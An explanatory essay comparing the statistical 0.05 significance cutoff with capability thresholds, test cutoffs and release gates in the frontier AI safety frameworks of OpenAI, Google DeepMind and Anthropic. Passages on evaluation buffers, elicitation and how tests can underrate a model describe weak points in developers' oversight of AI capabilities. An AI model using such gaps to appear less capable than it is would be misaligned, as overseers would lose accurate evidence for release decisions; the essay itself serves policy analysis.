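# Pass-fail thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks and the case against a single decisive cutoff

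## What are pass-fail thresholds in statistics and in AI safety frameworks?

A pass-fail threshold is a point on a scale that divides results into two categories. Examples include a school pass mark and the blood-pressure reading above which a doctor diagnoses hypertension. The best-known example in science is the 0.05 cutoff, which researchers have used for about a century to sort results into "statistically significant" and "not significant". Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published their own thresholds. When a model's abilities reach one, the company is supposed to apply stronger safeguards, and it may have to hold the model back until they are ready.

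Statisticians have long objected to the 0.05 cutoff for p-values, mainly because evidence varies in strength and a yes-or-no label discards that information. The thresholds in AI safety frameworks seem open to the same objection. Judging whether they are requires a basic understanding of both procedures.

### How a significance test works

*Statisticians respond to misuse and misinterpretation of “statistical significance” (p-values) in research*, an explainer in the online magazine RealKM, gives a small example. Researchers suspect that a new treatment for a serious disease works better than the current one. They find five pairs of similarly ill patients, randomly assign one patient in each pair to the new treatment and the other to the current one, and record which patient does better.

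The researchers begin with a null hypothesis, the starting assumption of a significance test. Here, the null hypothesis is that the treatments are equally good, so each has a 50-50 chance of producing the better outcome in any pair. The alternative hypothesis is that the new treatment has a better than 50-50 chance of doing so. A null hypothesis is usually a claim of no effect, but Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that researchers can just as well test whether an effect exceeds some stated size.

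Suppose the new treatment wins in all five pairs. If the null hypothesis were true, the probability of that result would be (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, which is 1/32 or about 0.03. This is the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions were true. If the new treatment had won four pairs out of five, the p-value would add the chance of five wins (1/32) to the chance of exactly four (5/32), because five wins would be more extreme. The total would be 6/32, or about 0.19. The test's other assumptions include that the assignment was random and that nobody chose to present this result because its p-value was small.

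*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which set out the American Statistical Association's position, stressed that a p-value describes the data in relation to a hypothesis and does not give the probability that the hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.03, for example, does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true.

Researchers compare the p-value with a cutoff, which they are supposed to fix before they see the data. By convention it is 0.05. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, they reject the null hypothesis and call the result significant. With five pairs, the result is significant only if all five are wins. Significance also depends on the alternative hypothesis. Researchers who wanted to detect a difference in either direction would have to count five losses as equally extreme, which would double the p-value for five wins to 0.06, just above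 the cutoff.

A yes-or-no test can raise a false alarm by reporting something absent, or it can miss something present (Type I and Type II errors, respectively). If the researchers announce an effect only when the new treatment wins all five pairs, and the treatments are equally good, they will raise a false alarm in about 3% of trials. How often they miss a real effect depends on how large it is. If the new treatment beats the old one in 80% of pairs, the probability that it wins all five is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.33, so the researchers would miss even this large effect about two times out of three.

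That figure of 0.33 is the power of the test, its probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The researchers could raise it by relaxing the rule and announcing an effect after four wins as well. Power against the same treatment would rise to about 74%, but the false-alarm rate would go from 3% to 19%, because moving the threshold trades one error against the other. Better data can reduce both errors. If the researchers recruited more patients, to make 20 pairs, they would need 15 wins to get a p-value under 0.05, and the test would have a power of about 80% with a false-alarm rate of only 2%.

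The verdict does not show how large the effect might be, so researchers also report a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that a test at the chosen cutoff would not reject. After five wins out of five, a one-sided 95% interval for the new treatment's true win rate runs from about 55% to 100%. After four wins, it starts at about 34%. The interval for four wins contains 50%, which is why the result is not significant, but it also contains 80% and 90%, so the result is far from showing that the treatments are equally good. As Greenland and colleagues explain, "95%" means that over many valid uses of the method, 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. Any one interval either contains it or does not.

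### What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and responding to severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. These frameworks most often cover help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

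The idea dates from 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, outlined it in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy that September, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do the same. By December 2025 there were twelve published frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers based on what models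 can do.

The basic form is a conditional promise, which Karnofsky (2024), who helped develop the idea, describes in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*: if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and if necessary the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. Part of the appeal was political, because people who expected dangerous capabilities within months could agree to the same commitment as people who doubted they would ever arrive. The doubters would expect it to require little beyond testing.

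The "if" in such a promise is a capability threshold, a written description of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Help is judged against what such people could do without the model. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, specifies help beyond what other available resources provide, so a model that only repeats a textbook would not meet the threshold.

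The "then" consists of safeguards, which are measures that reduce risk from a model. Some limit misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests or rules about who gets access. Others protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and the filters on the developer's own service don't apply to a stolen copy.

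Capability thresholds are one of three main kinds that Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes:

- A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> operations above which, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk.
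- A capability threshold is a line in terms of what a model can do, however much calculation went into it.
- A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, like the limits that aviation regulators set on catastrophic failures per flight hour.

Everybody ultimately cares about risk, but developers have little historical data for estimating it. Compute is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. Most developers have compromised by basing their thresholds on capability.

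### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model has the ability that a threshold describes. Karnofsky describes the experiment that would come closest to an answer for weapons. It would give determined people with moderate time and money, but no relevant expertise, some basic equipment and access to the model, tell them to produce and release a particular weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. Nobody can run this experiment, because the participants would be trying to release a real weapon.

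Evaluators use tests that approximate weapons production. They can give participants laboratory tasks that resemble its hardest steps but involve a harmless organism. More often, they ask the model questions about biology or chemistry, which is much quicker and cheaper. These questions are usually designed to be easier than the real task, so if a model does badly on them, the developer can reasonably argue that it could not do the real task either. But a model that answers them well may still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. Failing to rule out a capability therefore does not show that the model has it, much as a non-significant result does not show that the null hypothesis is true.

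Test scores can understate or overstate a model's ability. A model may do better with different prompts, further training or more tools, so evaluators put effort into elicitation, which means drawing out its full ability. It may also have seen similar questions in training and be reciting the answers. Because tests can underestimate a model, developers often leave a buffer and act when the model appears to be nearing the threshold. Acting early can lead to false alarms, and METR worried in 2023 that evaluators might be unable to build tests that catch early warning signs without constantly raising them.

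### Capability threshold, test cutoff and release gate

A framework can draw a line in three places, though people speak loosely of a model "crossing the threshold". The capability threshold is a written description that uses words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", and usually no number. A test cutoff is the score on a particular evaluation that counts as evidence that a model has reached, or may have reached, the capability threshold. The release gate is the rule or decision that determines whether the developer may deploy the model, and under which safeguards.

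An invented case shows how they fit together. A developer's capability threshold is the ability to give novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. As a quick check, the developer writes 100 questions on laboratory troubleshooting and decides in advance that 60 correct answers will count as a warning. A new model gets 63, which is over the test cutoff. The developer judges that the model has reached the capability threshold only after bringing in biologists, who study it for some weeks and conclude that it probably can give novices meaningful help. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and may do so if its filters and security are good enough.

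Real frameworks have similar parts under different names. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on its automated tests. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores with other evidence to judge whether a model has reached the capability threshold. The panel then makes a separate recommendation about safeguards and deployment, and the company's leadership decides. Constantin reported in August 2026 that a revision was under way (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the corresponding terms "Critical Capability Levels", "alert thresholds" and "risk acceptance determination".

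A model can be over one of the three lines and under another. If the biologists in the invented case had found that the model was good at quizzes but useless in a laboratory, it would have been over the test cutoff and under the capability threshold. A model can also be over the capability threshold and still get through the release gate. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if they had passed it and the required safeguards were in place. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels, and that release would require stronger safeguards. A framework may also lack one of the lines. Anthropic now keeps written capability thresholds but declines to specify in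 much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed them.

The statistical critique may apply differently to each line, and an argument that rules out a test cutoff might not rule out a release gate. The test cutoff is most like 0.05, since both are numbers chosen in advance and applied to a noisy measurement. The capability threshold is more like the hypothesis being tested, and its wording may not mark a real boundary in an ability that grows gradually. The release gate is a choice of action, which a developer has to make for a finished model even if the evidence is poor. Wasserstein and Lazar criticize bright lines but accept that practical considerations often force a yes-or-no decision.

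| | Significance test | Capability assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers or developers measure | How far the data depart from what the null hypothesis predicts | How well a model performs on tasks related to severe harm |
| Where the line is | Usually a p-value of 0.05 | A written capability threshold, often with cutoffs on particular tests |
| What they call the two categories | "Significant" and "not significant" | Threshold reached (or possibly reached) and not reached |
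| What follows | Researchers claim a finding, or do not | The developer strengthens safeguards before release, or relies on existing ones |

In both procedures, people reduce something that varies by degree to one of two labels and then act on the label. Which faults of the significance test do capability thresholds share, and at which of the three lines?

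## What is wrong with treating the 0.05 cutoff as decisive?

Researchers have kept the 0.05 cutoff largely out of habit. Ronald Fisher, who popularized significance tests in the 1920s, used it in his calculations but cautioned against prescribing any fixed threshold, as Machete recounts in *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026). In 2014 the statistician George Cobb observed that universities teach 0.05 because journals use it, and journals use it because researchers learned it at university. Wasserstein and Lazar trace the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement partly to his remark. In that statement, the association advised against basing conclusions or decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

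Others soon went further. In March 2019 an editorial in one of the association's journals urged researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant", as Mayo and Hand report in *Statistical significance and its critics* (2022). *Scientists rise up against statistical significance* (Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, 2019) made a similar appeal in *Nature* the same month, with more than 800 signatories. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (McShane, Gal and colleagues, 2017) gives a fuller version of the argument.

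### Similar evidence gets opposite labels

The most familiar complaint about the 0.05 cutoff is that it counts a p-value of 0.049 as significant but not one of 0.051, though the evidence is practically the same. This complaint is weaker than it looks, because any rule with two outcomes has close cases. As Gelman points out in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), there is no big difference between someone aged 18 and someone a day younger, but only one of them can vote, and that is no reason to abolish the voting age.

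Gelman's own objection is that even p-values far apart can represent similar evidence. In an example he and Hal Stern gave in 2006, two independent studies estimate the effect of the same treatment. The estimates are 25 and 10, each with a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 10. The first estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero, so its p-value is about 0.01. The second is one standard error from zero, so its p-value is about 0.32.

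The two studies' results do not differ significantly from each other, even though only the first is significant. Their estimates differ by 15. Chance errors in independent estimates combine as squares, so the standard error of the difference is √(10<sup>2</sup> + 10<sup>2</sup>), or about 14. The difference is therefore only 1.1 standard errors from zero, and its p-value is about 0.29. With a difference this small relative to its error, it would be a mistake to say that the second study failed to confirm the effect found in the first.

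The same thing can happen with more extreme p-values. Almost everyone would ignore a p-value of 0.2 and take 0.005 as strong evidence, but Gelman calculates that two runs of an identical experiment could easily produce both. Suppose two teams each run the five-pair trial described earlier, and the new treatment really wins 80% of pairs. About 44% of the time, exactly one team will get a significant result. Anyone who compared only whether each result was significant would mistake this chance difference for a failed replication. Trained researchers make this mistake too. In a blog post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, Gelman mentions seeing it twice in a couple of weeks, in a talk by a leading political scientist and a paper by a psychologist.

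### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

As the five-pair trial showed, a small study can easily miss a large effect. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. That gave them only a 5% chance of getting a significant result if the difference they considered worthwhile existed. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

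Mistakes like this can delay good treatments. By the time of Altman and Bland's article, researchers had run 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, in heart attack patients. Only five of the trials had statistically significant results, and doctors were slow to recognize the drugs' value. When researchers pooled the trials, they found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

The error is more dangerous when the question is whether something causes harm. Altman and Bland asked whether the absence of clear evidence justified inaction on several suspected hazards, including the possible transmission of BSE, or mad cow disease, from cattle. The next year, the British government announced a probable link between BSE and a fatal human brain disease. A more recent dispute concerns a virus that may threaten wild Pacific salmon. According to *Next steps after airing disagreement on a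 scientific issue with policy implications*, one team tested three hypotheses about the costs of viral infection to the fish and rejected all three because the results were not significant.

Defenders of significance tests agree that this is a fallacy. Mayo and Hand think the solution is to explain the fallacy and keep the test, but decades of explanation have had limited success. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*, found that misreading of non-significant trial results was common, and Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, complains that many biologists still take such results as evidence of no effect. Dropping the label might not solve the problem either, since the researchers in the bleeding trial had a confidence interval and still concluded that the treatments were equal.

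To support a claim of no meaningful effect, researchers need a different test, and Halsey recommends equivalence tests. Researchers first decide the largest effect they would consider unimportant, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If doctors had decided that a difference of under five percentage points was unimportant, an interval stretching to 20 points would not have ruled out an important one.

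### An effect of exactly zero is rarely plausible

McShane and colleagues argue that in medicine and the social sciences the usual null hypothesis, an effect of exactly zero, is almost always false, because effects tend to be small and variable between people rather than zero. The usual test also assumes no systematic error, such as faulty measurements or patients who drop out because the treatment made them ill. Researchers therefore often test a hypothesis they had little reason to believe, and whether they reject it depends heavily on how much data they collect. Suppose a new treatment wins 51% of pairs. It would be almost indistinguishable from a treatment that wins half in a trial of five pairs, but a trial of 40,000 pairs would usually produce a p-value below 0.001.

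Rejecting the null hypothesis is also weaker evidence for the alternative than researchers tend to assume. An effect that is "not exactly zero" could mean a win rate of 51% or 90%, so, as Machete notes, a test has no single miss rate for the whole alternative hypothesis. A biased trial can also produce a small p-value even if the treatment does nothing. Suppose a psychologist predicts that a breathing exercise will improve exam results by reducing anxiety, and students who do the exercise score higher, with a p-value of 0.01. The result is evidence against pure chance, but it doesn't show that reduced anxiety caused the improvement, since the students may have been more alert. McShane and colleagues call it a logical fallacy to treat the rejection of a null hypothesis as proof of the researcher's preferred explanation.

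Researchers can avoid some of this by choosing a better null hypothesis. Mayo and Hand cite a trial of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine whose null hypothesis was that efficacy did not exceed 30%. Rejecting that is informative, because a vaccine could have some effect and still not be worth using. This is a good defence of significance tests as a method, but McShane and colleagues object to how people use them, and say the overwhelming majority of applications still use a null hypothesis of exactly zero effect.

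### Other information drops out of view

McShane and colleagues describe the usual procedure in scientific publishing as lexicographic, meaning that it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same. Likewise, a result must reach statistical significance before editors and readers consider earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the study, and real-world costs and benefits.

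A 0.05 cutoff can also obscure the size of an effect, because a p-value combines size with precision. If one drug lowers blood pressure by 1 point, with a standard error of 0.25, and another lowers it by 10 points, with a standard error of 6, the first result has a p-value below 0.001 and the second has one of about 0.10. Only the first passes the cutoff, even though its effect is trivial and the second drug may be a major advance that needs a larger trial. In experiments that McShane and colleagues summarize, researchers in medicine, psychology, economics and other fields focused on whether the p-value was below 0.05 and ignored the size of the difference between treatments. Some did so even when the question was only about describing the data, for which the p-value was irrelevant. Statisticians made similar errors.

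Earlier evidence matters because the same p-value should persuade us less when the hypothesis was a long shot. Machete gives a formula for the share of significant results that are false alarms:

αφ / (αφ + (1 − β)(1 − φ))

Here α is the cutoff, φ is the proportion of tested null hypotheses that are true, and 1 − β is the power. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses at the 0.05 cutoff with 80% power. If only 100 of the effects are real, they will detect about 80 of them and get about 45 false positives, so 36% of their significant results will be wrong. If 500 are real, they will detect about 400 and get about 25 false positives, so only 6% will be wrong.

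### Selecting by significance exaggerates effects

If journals mostly publish significant results, the published effect estimates will be too large on average. Gelman (2017), in *The Failure of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing When Studying Incremental Changes*, argues that this is a serious problem when effects are small and measurements are noisy.

Suppose the true effect in the two-study example is 10, and many teams measure it, each with a standard error of 10. To get a p-value under 0.05, a team needs an estimate of at least 19.6 (or an equally extreme negative one). Only about 17% of teams will get one, and their estimates will average about 25. If journals publish only those results, readers will believe the effect is two and a half times its real size, even if every team was honest and calculated correctly. More precise measurement mostly solves the problem. With a standard error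 of 3, more than 90% of teams would reach significance, and their estimates would average about 10.5.

A decisive cutoff gives researchers an incentive to run many small, noisy studies instead of a few large ones. McShane and colleagues note that the small studies can produce more significant results for the same effort. Researchers can also try several analyses and report whichever one is significant. Mayo and Hand calculate that if someone makes 20 independent comparisons and none of the effects is real, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at 0.05.

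### Should the cutoff be lower, or different for each study?

In 2018 Daniel Benjamin and 71 coauthors proposed lowering the cutoff to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and treating results between 0.005 and 0.05 as only suggestive. They argued that a p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence because the data are only about 2.5 to 3.4 times as probable under the alternative hypothesis as under the null. At 0.005 they are roughly 14 to 26 times as probable. They also found that in psychology and experimental economics, results below 0.005 had replicated about twice as often as results between 0.005 and 0.05.

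In the case where 100 of 1,000 effects are real, a lower cutoff would reduce false alarms from 45 to about 5. But unless the studies were larger, power would fall from 80% to about 50%, so researchers would detect only about 50 of the real effects. Restoring 80% power would require about 70% more participants. Machete finds that false alarms still become a smaller share of significant results, but criticizes Benjamin and his coauthors for not working out how many more effects researchers would miss.

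A lower cutoff would also make exaggeration worse among the results that passed. In the example with a true effect of 10 and a standard error of 10, the average significant estimate would rise from 25 to about 32. McShane and colleagues point out that the order of studies would also affect the verdict. Suppose one study of an effect has a p-value of 0.001 and another has one of 0.03. If the stronger result came first, the weaker one would count as a successful replication, but in the reverse order the replication would count as a failure, even though the evidence is the same.

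Mayo and Hand reject the idea that a p-value should match the probability that a hypothesis is true, though they do not object to a lower cutoff as such. They quote the statistician Stephen Senn, who compares such matching to replacing a minimum height of 6 feet for police recruits with a minimum weight of 6 stone.

Daniël Lakens and colleagues replied to Benjamin's group in 2018 that no default suits every study, and that researchers should choose and justify a cutoff for each one. Their view fits the arithmetic. If 100 of 1,000 tested effects are real, moving from 0.05 to 0.005 avoids about 40 false alarms but adds 30 misses, which is worthwhile if the two errors are equally bad. If 500 are real, the move avoids about 22 false alarms but adds 150 misses, which is worthwhile only if a false alarm is nearly seven times as bad as a miss. Benjamin's group themselves accepted that the best cutoff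 depends on the prior odds and on how bad one error is relative to the other.

Researchers rarely know enough to justify a particular cutoff. According to Machete, it is impossible in practice to know what proportion of null hypotheses are true, and people can disagree about how bad it would be to miss a real effect. A researcher could also pick whichever cutoff suits the results, so the justification is worth little unless it comes before the data.

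### Would abandoning the cutoff make bias worse?

Some defenders of the cutoff fear that without a common rule, researchers could more easily claim whatever they liked. John Ioannidis, known for his work on why published findings are often false, warned in 2019 that fields that resist refutation could "hide behind the abolition of statistical significance".

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science, and David Hand, a statistician, argue that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed its flaws. Researchers therefore have to specify in advance at least some results that will not count in the claim's favour. This means setting a threshold, so, as Mayo and Hand write, "without thresholds there are no tests." Cutoffs also let statisticians correct for repeated attempts. Someone who makes 20 comparisons can divide the cutoff by 20, to 0.0025, which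 brings the chance of even one false alarm back below 5%. Some opponents of cutoffs accept that abandoning them would rule out this kind of correction, but say that researchers shouldn't attempt it anyway.

Mayo and Hand's main example is Scott Harkonen, the chief executive of the drug company InterMune. The company's trial of a drug for a fatal lung disease did not show a significant improvement on its main measure or on ten secondary ones. He then searched the data, found a subgroup of patients in which the drug seemed to prolong life, and announced a survival benefit without saying how he had found it. A US court convicted him of wire fraud. In his later appeals, he and his defenders argued that the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement had discredited the statistical reasoning behind the conviction.

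The statement was a poor defence, because Wasserstein and Lazar say that researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored and how they chose which results to report. A reader who knew about Harkonen's search would have distrusted the result with or without a cutoff. But disclosure doesn't do everything that a cutoff does. The company had a main measure and a standard for success, so outsiders could say that the trial had failed. That would have been harder if the company had only promised to weigh all the evidence.

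Four critics of the cutoff, including McShane and Gelman, answered Ioannidis in *Abandoning statistical significance is both sensible and practical* (Amrhein, Gelman and colleagues, 2019). McShane, Gelman and other coauthors had already argued that the cutoff is a weaker check on bias than it appears. The p-value depends on many choices, such as which patients to exclude and which statistical model to use, and editors already use their judgment to decide what to publish. This is true, but Mayo and Hand can reply that people will search for impressive results whatever measure they report. Abandoning the cutoff would also make it harder to hold them to a plan.

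Mayo and Hand also answer the complaint that tests ignore the size of effects. They recommend working out how well the data support a range of claims. In the study with an estimate of 25 and a standard error of 10, a true effect of only 5 would produce an estimate below 25 about 98% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the effect is larger than 5. A true effect of 30 would produce an estimate below 25 only 31% of the time, so the result is poor evidence that the effect is larger than 30. By the same reasoning, the other study, with its estimate of 10, is good evidence that the effect is smaller than 30. The two studies no longer seem to conflict, because both are compatible with an effect between 5 and 30.

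This is a strong defence of significance tests, but it does little to support the labels. Mayo and Hand want researchers to report the actual p-value and say which effect sizes the data support, and they oppose routine use of one cutoff for everything. *Throwing out the Hypothesis-Testing Baby with the Statistically-Significant Bathwater*, a reply to the comment in *Nature*, proposes a middle position, retiring significance but keeping hypothesis tests.

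### Reporting evidence and making decisions

People on both sides often confuse the claim that researchers should not report evidence in two categories with the claim that nobody should use a cutoff to make a decision.

The case for the first claim is good. A p-value or an interval already contains whatever information the label does, and the label encourages the mistakes described above. Mayo and Hand object that doctors classify blood pressure as high or normal while also recording the reading. Labels and numbers can coexist, but judging by the experiments that McShane and colleagues describe, readers who have both tend to rely on the label.

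Most researchers still use the 0.05 cutoff despite the criticism. *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned p-values in 2015, but *The New England Journal of Medicine* decided in 2019 to keep significance thresholds. Its editors wrote that doctors and regulators have to make decisions and that p-values with properly calculated thresholds have a role in those decisions. In May 2026 Machete still described use of the 0.05 threshold as "almost standard".

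The second claim is much harder to defend, and the leading critics mostly don't make it. *abandon retire statistical significance your chance to sign a petition* (2019), a blog post by Gelman, quotes Amrhein, Greenland and McShane's reply in *Nature* to the objection that yes-or-no decisions require significance. They answer that regulators, policymakers and businesses should base such decisions on costs, benefits and likelihoods. This approach can still produce a sharp cutoff. McShane and colleagues give the example of a firm deciding which customers to send a costly offer, and suggest choosing only those from whom it expects a profit. If each offer costs $5 and each sale earns $50 before that cost, the firm should send the offer to anyone with more than a 10% chance of buying. That cutoff is calculated from the cost and earnings, so it changes when they do.

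The American Statistical Association's president convened a task force in 2019 because people might mistake that year's editorial for official policy. The task force reached a similar conclusion on this question. In the *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021), it argued that scientists should not abandon p-values and significance tests. Its members wrote that "thresholds are helpful when actions are required", and that people who need one should define it according to the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision.

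The task force and McShane and colleagues still disagree about whether the p-value is a sensible quantity for the cutoff. The task force says comparing it with a fixed level can be useful. McShane and colleagues think it seldom is, because a p-value measures how badly the data fit one null hypothesis and has no general connection to what anyone would gain or lose by acting.

In 2022 Mayo and Hand described the US Food and Drug Administration as generally requiring a significant result in two trials to approve a drug. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial in each trial, it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in both. But if a useful drug has an 80% chance of success in each, it will pass both only 64% of the time. That trade-off may be reasonable for a new headache pill when pharmacies already sell several good ones. For a fatal disease with no treatment, rejecting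 a useful drug more than a third of the time could lead to many deaths, and regulators cannot tell from the p-values alone whether the protection against useless drugs is worth that risk.

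## How do developers' frameworks turn a threshold into a decision?

Under the FDA's two-trial rule, a company that misses the statistical cutoff usually cannot sell its drug. In the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a test score affects the decision less directly, because the developer determines whether the model has reached a capability threshold and judges the safeguards before deciding.

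### OpenAI's path from test score to release

The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, sets thresholds in the three usual areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research. OpenAI chose these areas using five criteria, one of which is that the ability must be measurable. Nuclear weapons have no threshold, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and the company cannot fully study the problem. A danger may therefore lack a threshold because it is hard to test for, not because it is small.

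Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and one that reaches "Critical" may open an unprecedented route. For AI research, the High threshold is an effect "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. One sign would be a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, if that pace lasted for several months.

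OpenAI starts with automated tests, for which it has set indicative thresholds in advance. It runs them on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and has the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The panel can find that the model has or has not reached a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

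If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a second report, on safeguards. They list the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest other conditions, such as releasing the model to fewer people.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the members of the advisory panel for one-year terms and can act without the panel's advice. The panel has no veto, but a committee of the board can review the decision and the board can reverse it.

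The two thresholds also differ in when they take effect. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical level needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. In April 2025 the company had not specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra.

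Eleven days later OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was doing so because models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that the company had mostly imagined in 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that safeguards are needed throughout training, since models can do damage before anyone considers releasing them. The company was still working on a framework for these practices in late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, arranges safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December, so the April 2025 text remains in place.

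That text also lets OpenAI lower its own release requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Two models with identical abilities could therefore need different safeguards, depending on what competitors had released.

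### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind sets its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at the point where a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. In the February 2025 version of its framework, a model reached the first level for weapons of mass destruction if it could significantly help someone with few resources follow dual-use scientific protocols (procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses). The help had to be enough to substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties.

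The company pairs these levels with early-warning tests that have alert thresholds. It aims to set each threshold low enough that a model will trigger the alert before it has any chance of reaching the Critical Capability Level between one round of tests and the next. An alert is a reason to investigate. Under the 2025 version, staff then assessed how close the model was to the level and drew up a response plan, which one of the company's governance councils had to approve. A council also had to accept a safety case before the general release of a model that had reached the level. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

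The gap between the alert and the dangerous level is a buffer against progress between tests. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to repeat its tests each time effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute combines the amount of calculation in training with improvements in the efficiency of the methods. A model could improve a good deal in such an interval, so an alert placed exactly at the dangerous level might come too late.

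Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a sixfold buffer, also in effective compute. If a developer sets its alert six times below the capability threshold and tests again after every fourfold increase, a model that falls just short of triggering the alert is about six times below the threshold. Its successor at the next test is still 1.5 times below, so the developer has time to prepare.

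This works only if the test is accurate. If the test underrates the model by a factor of two, the first model was only three times below the threshold. Its successor, with four times the effective compute, is already a third past the threshold when the developer tests it. A buffer has to cover both the growth between tests and the error in the tests. The developer can make the buffer larger, but more harmless models will then set off the alert, just as announcing an effect after four wins out of five raised the false-alarm rate in the drug trial.

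Anthropic found that it could not measure its buffer. In its account of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish a sixfold gap. That would have required predicting how a model with six times the effective compute would perform. Testers could not do this confidently with their techniques, so they relied on rough estimates. The company thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it accepted that it might need real predictions later.

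### How Anthropic moved away from fixed cutoffs

The buffer was part of a fairly mechanical system. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic specified in advance which tests would show whether a model had reached a threshold, and its board approved them. Anthropic also set some of the testing procedure, such as devoting 1% of compute to elicitation.

Anthropic replaced much of this in October 2024. Staff now had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, instead of checking it against a list of tests. Anthropic explains in its changelog that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too conservative compared with the ability that mattered. The best tests were also changing too quickly for the board to approve each one. Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer and the 1% rule, and asked testers to match the effort of a likely attacker and to estimate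 informally how much capability further progress would add.

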